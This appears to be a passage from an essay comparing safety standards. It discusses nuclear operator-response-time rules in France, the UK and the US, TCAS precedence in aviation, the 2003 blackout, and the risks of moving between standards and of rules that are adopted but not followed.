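If differences between standards were dangerous in themselves, nuclear power would be a worrying case. Designers of a nuclear plant have to assume a minimum time before the operators do anything useful in an accident, and automatic systems must keep the reactor safe until then. Countries have not agreed on one figure:

| Where | Control room | Elsewhere in the plant |
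|---|---|---|
| France, reactors already operating in 2018 | 20 minutes | 35 minutes |
| France, the newer Flamanville EPR | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| United Kingdom | About 30 minutes | No fixed figure |
| International Atomic Energy Agency guidance | 30 minutes, as an example | 60 minutes, as an example |
| United States | Calculated for particular actions | Calculated for particular actions |

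The French figures come from IRSN (2018), then the country's nuclear safety institute, and the British and international ones from ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for the UK regulator's inspectors. Neither the French nor the British rules use the often-cited 10-minute figure. The American Nuclear Society (2024) publishes the current US industry standard, which gives methods for calculating and validating the time needed for manual actions. According to an earlier description from GlobalSpec, the criteria also help determine whether an operator may perform an action or it must be automatic.

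Standards that use the same number can still differ. Western Europe's nuclear regulators count 30 minutes from the event that starts the accident, but Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation counts from when the operator gets a signal that a safety system is needed. If the plant takes two minutes to detect the fault, the operator has 28 minutes under the European wording and 30 under the British.

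The best-known nuclear power plant accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, are not usually blamed on such a difference. This is most likely because the plants do not act together, so an operator in France never has to predict how long one in Britain will take to open a valve. The figure is also an instruction to designers, and operators can act sooner if they understand the problem. But serious reactor accidents are rare, so the lack of any blamed on such a difference would prove little by itself.

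A harmless difference between countries' rules can still point to a weakness in one plant. The French regulator asked the power company EDF to test its older reactors against the EPR's longer times. The analysis showed that for some leaks in the cooling circuit of a shut-down 900-megawatt reactor, operators had only 21 minutes to act. That meets the 20-minute rule but is nine minutes short of the 30-minute one. IRSN wanted EDF to study whether emergency cooling could start automatically in these cases. EDF maintained that the risk was already acceptable and that the EPR's extra safety systems had to be part of a plant's original design.

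The French example supports keeping some variety in standards. The newer rule revealed, without an accident, a thin margin that the older one had hidden, and no other country had to change its rules.

ONR's 30-minute figure is meant to limit reliance on people just after an accident begins, when they are most likely to make mistakes. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from measuring how long operators need. Boeing's four-second figure had no good evidence behind it either. If 30 minutes is longer than operators need, the plant has more automatic protection than necessary, but if four seconds is too short, a crew has to rescue an aircraft designed on the assumption that they would respond faster.

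### Who decides, which numbers, and whose equipment

People who call for common standards often mean different things. The least demanding standard is an agreement on who decides when two instructions conflict. ICAO's rule that pilots follow TCAS over a controller can work across airlines with different aircraft, training and even versions of TCAS. Under a similar rule in ONR's guide, reactor operators may start a safety system early, but in the first 30 minutes they should not be able to switch off one that is working properly and still needed. Such a rule, if enforced at Three Mile Island, might have prevented operators from shutting off the cooling pumps.

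When one organisation's limit affects another's equipment, their limits need to be compatible, but they do not have to be equal. Spain could have widened its thin voltage margin by lowering the grid's limit or by requiring plants to withstand higher voltages, and neither would have required Portugal to change anything.

Neither kind of agreement requires identical equipment, and identical equipment can make failures worse. In 2003, AEP's alarms worked while FirstEnergy's were frozen, so AEP could phone with a warning. If both companies had run the same software with the same fault, they could have lost their alarms on the same afternoon. The companies did need compatible data. MISO's model depended on data links and matching names for each line, and it failed twice that day because information about a line had not reached it.

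The case for a common rule is strongest on whether a person or a machine decides, particularly when people have only seconds to decide. It is weaker on numbers, where a common method may be enough, and weakest on equipment.

### The danger while the rules are changing

Even a good common rule can increase risk while people are switching to it. In the earlier model of conflicting orders, the chance that both aircraft go the same way is *p*(1−*p*), where *p* is the share of crews that obey TCAS. If *p* rises steadily from zero to one, that chance averages one in six over the changeover. A ten-year transition therefore creates ten times as many dangerous combinations as a one-year transition with the same annual traffic.

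This is an argument for switching standards quickly, and for simultaneously switching everyone who interacts. Sweden moved its road traffic from the left to the right in a single night in September 1967, because drivers following different rules would have collided. Nuclear regulators can move more slowly because old and new reactors do not interact in this way. France accepts that reactors built to old and new requirements will run side by side for years. *Modernisation for Maintaining and Improving Safety at Nordic Nuclear Power Plants* (Hammar, Wahlström and Simola, 1998) compares how Finland and Sweden applied new safety requirements to old plants.

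Moving quickly has its own risks, because training and procedures may not be ready. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers in several countries about automated systems. In allAfrica's *Air Traffic Control Is Becoming More Automated. Is Regulation Keeping Up?* (2026), she reports that training had not fully prepared them and that procedures written for older systems did not fit the new ones. She also cites a 69% rise in South African general aviation accidents in 2021–2022. That rise is poor evidence against automation, because the comparison year fell during the pandemic and general aviation includes a lot of private flying that has little to do with automated air traffic control.

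### Adopting a rule and following it

Hendrikse also warns that regulators may lack the skills to notice when daily work drifts from official procedures. The same gap between adopting a rule and following it existed in 2003. NERC's policies required regional operators to coordinate, and NERC had audited the reliability plans of MISO and PJM in late 2002. Nine months later, the two operators still had no joint procedure for a problem near their boundary.

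Penalties make a rule harder to ignore, but they may also encourage companies to do whatever an auditor can most easily check. The task force complained that NERC's standards were often administrative and technical rather than focused on results. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for failed alarms by reading it, but to find out whether anyone follows it, they would have to turn the alarms off during a drill and see how long the control room takes to notice.
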